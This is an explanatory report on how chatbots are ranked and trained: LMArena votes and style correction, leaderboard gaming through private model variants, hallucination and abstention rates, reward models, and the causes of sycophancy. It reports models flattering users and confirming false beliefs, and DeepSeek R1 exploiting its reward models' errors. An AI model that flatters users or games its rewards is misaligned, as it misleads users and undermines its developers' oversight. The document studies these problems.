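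### Public votes on chatbots

Companies also compete for the public's votes on LMArena, the website long known as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then reveals which models wrote them. LMArena fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes and ranks the models by their estimated strength. On its scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning, and a 100-point lead to a 64 per cent chance.

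Longer answers with more formatting tend to win votes. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who helped run the site, introduced a correction for this in *Does Style Matter?* They added a term for style to the formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) + γ × style difference))

The style difference covers length, headings, bold text and lists, and the votes determine γ, the weight of each. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers and wins 60 per cent of the votes for that reason alone. Without the correction, it would lead by 70 points. The correction attributes the extra votes to length and removes the lead. When the researchers applied the correction to real votes, small models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

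The correction can remove too much, since some answers are longer because they are more complete. It also removes only the features it measures, which do not include flattery or false statements that sound convincing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena's voters tended to prefer agreeable answers even when the user's moral claim was invalid.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticised how the site treated developers. Some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open models together received about 30 per cent. A developer can use such data to train models on the kinds of prompts that voters write.

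Picking the highest-scoring of many versions raises the score even if all are equally good. If each version's score has a typical error of 10 points, the highest of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. That advantage fades if the model collects new votes after its release. But if the versions really differ, the winner will be the one that voters like best, and its lead will last. The organisers replied that their policy on private testing was public and open to every developer, and they disputed some of the paper's figures.

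A model tuned to win votes can differ considerably from the one released to the public, as happened with Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta advertised second place on the LMArena leaderboard for an experimental version that it had optimised for conversation. The downloadable version ranked much lower when LMArena added it. LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was customised for human preference.

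### Wrong answers and declined answers

Neither votes nor ratings give the rate of fluent errors, which requires checking answers against known facts. The result also depends on how the test treats "I don't know", since ordinary grading rewards guessing. OpenAI's summary for general readers of the work by Kalai and colleagues compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

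| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Ranked by accuracy alone, o4-mini was slightly ahead of the newer model, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model improved mostly by declining to answer. When it answered, it was wrong 54 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for o4-mini.

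These rates are much higher than a typical user would encounter, because SimpleQA uses questions that an earlier OpenAI model had got wrong. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, reports a test in which the prompts resembled ordinary ChatGPT traffic and the models could search the web. GPT-5's reasoning version made at least one major factual error in 4.8 per cent of its answers, compared with 22 per cent for the earlier reasoning model o3. For the versions that answer without lengthy reasoning, the figures were 11.6 per cent for GPT-5 and 20.6 per cent for GPT-4o.

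Another language model checked the answers, and the developer ran the test on its own products. The figures also count answers that contain an error rather than individual errors, so a model could lower its rate by including less in each answer. They show a clear improvement from one generation to the next, but not how much came from better pretraining, web search, ratings or automatic checks.

### What human ratings still do

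InstructGPT had a single reward model, but OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes several rewards in the reinforcement-learning stage. These take into account whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI doesn't give the weight of each reward or say how much of the main one comes from paid annotators. The example answers used in training also now come from existing models as well as people.

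DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has described in more detail how it trained R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. Simple programs checked R1's answers in mathematics and programming. For general requests, which programs cannot check, R1 learned from reward models. DeepSeek trained the reward model for helpfulness on comparisons between pairs of answers made by another of its language models, so human preferences influenced R1 mostly through text and the earlier training of the model that made the comparisons. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on them led R1 to exploit the reward models' errors.

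People also write example answers and the rules that automatic graders apply, and their votes and clicks help companies decide which version to release. These votes and clicks can matter even if no rating enters the reward, because a company that trains ten versions and releases the one users like best is doing best-of-N selection on whole models. In the GPT-4o case, users' approval influenced both the training and the decision to release the resulting model.

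### Several causes for the same behaviour

An assistant can become more agreeable without any new ratings. The French article *Les modèles d'IA programmés pour tenir compte des sentiments des utilisateurs* describes experiments at the Oxford Internet Institute, where researchers fine-tuned several models, including Llama, Mistral and GPT-4o, to write more warmly while keeping their facts accurate. The warmer models were about 60 per cent more likely to give a wrong answer. They were also more likely to confirm a user's false beliefs, especially when the user said they were sad. Models trained to sound colder did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better.

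This suggests that a warm style can bring agreement with it, perhaps because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other. Ratings may still be partly responsible, since GPT-4o had already been trained on them before the Oxford researchers started. That training may have linked warmth with agreement, and fine-tuning for warmth may then have strengthened both.

An assistant's behaviour can also change while its parameters stay the same. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe reports that researchers at MIT and Penn State University found that models often became more agreeable over long conversations when they remembered past conversations or stored a profile of the user. OpenAI says that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. BERT, which was not trained on ratings, would repeat a wrong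 word from its prompt. So a longer record of a user's opinions could plausibly make a next-token model more likely to express those opinions too.

"Sycophancy" may also cover several separate habits. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes a paper that four researchers presented at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in October 2026. They found separate patterns inside models for flattery, for agreeing with a user who is wrong, and for agreeing with one who is right. They could strengthen or weaken each habit by adjusting its pattern, without much effect on the other two. A developer could therefore remove the compliments that annoy users without reducing agreement with false claims. The findings explain how a finished model produces a habit, but not whether it acquired the habit from text, example answers or ratings.

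Coirault (2026), in *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?*, reports that researchers have found a way to limit chatbots' agreement with users who are wrong. The researchers' paper (de la Loza and Madisetti, *ACM AI Letters*, 30 September 2026) reused 16 existing test scenarios, so a different result on just one of them would change the overall rate by about 6 percentage points. Even a large and reliable reduction would not show what causes the agreement, because a remedy can suppress a behaviour without undoing whatever produced it.

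OpenAI could test its explanation by repeating the April 2025 training without the reward based on users' clicks and with no other changes. If the flattery disappeared, that reward would have been necessary for it, though perhaps only in combination with the other changes made in April. OpenAI reports no such test in either of its accounts.
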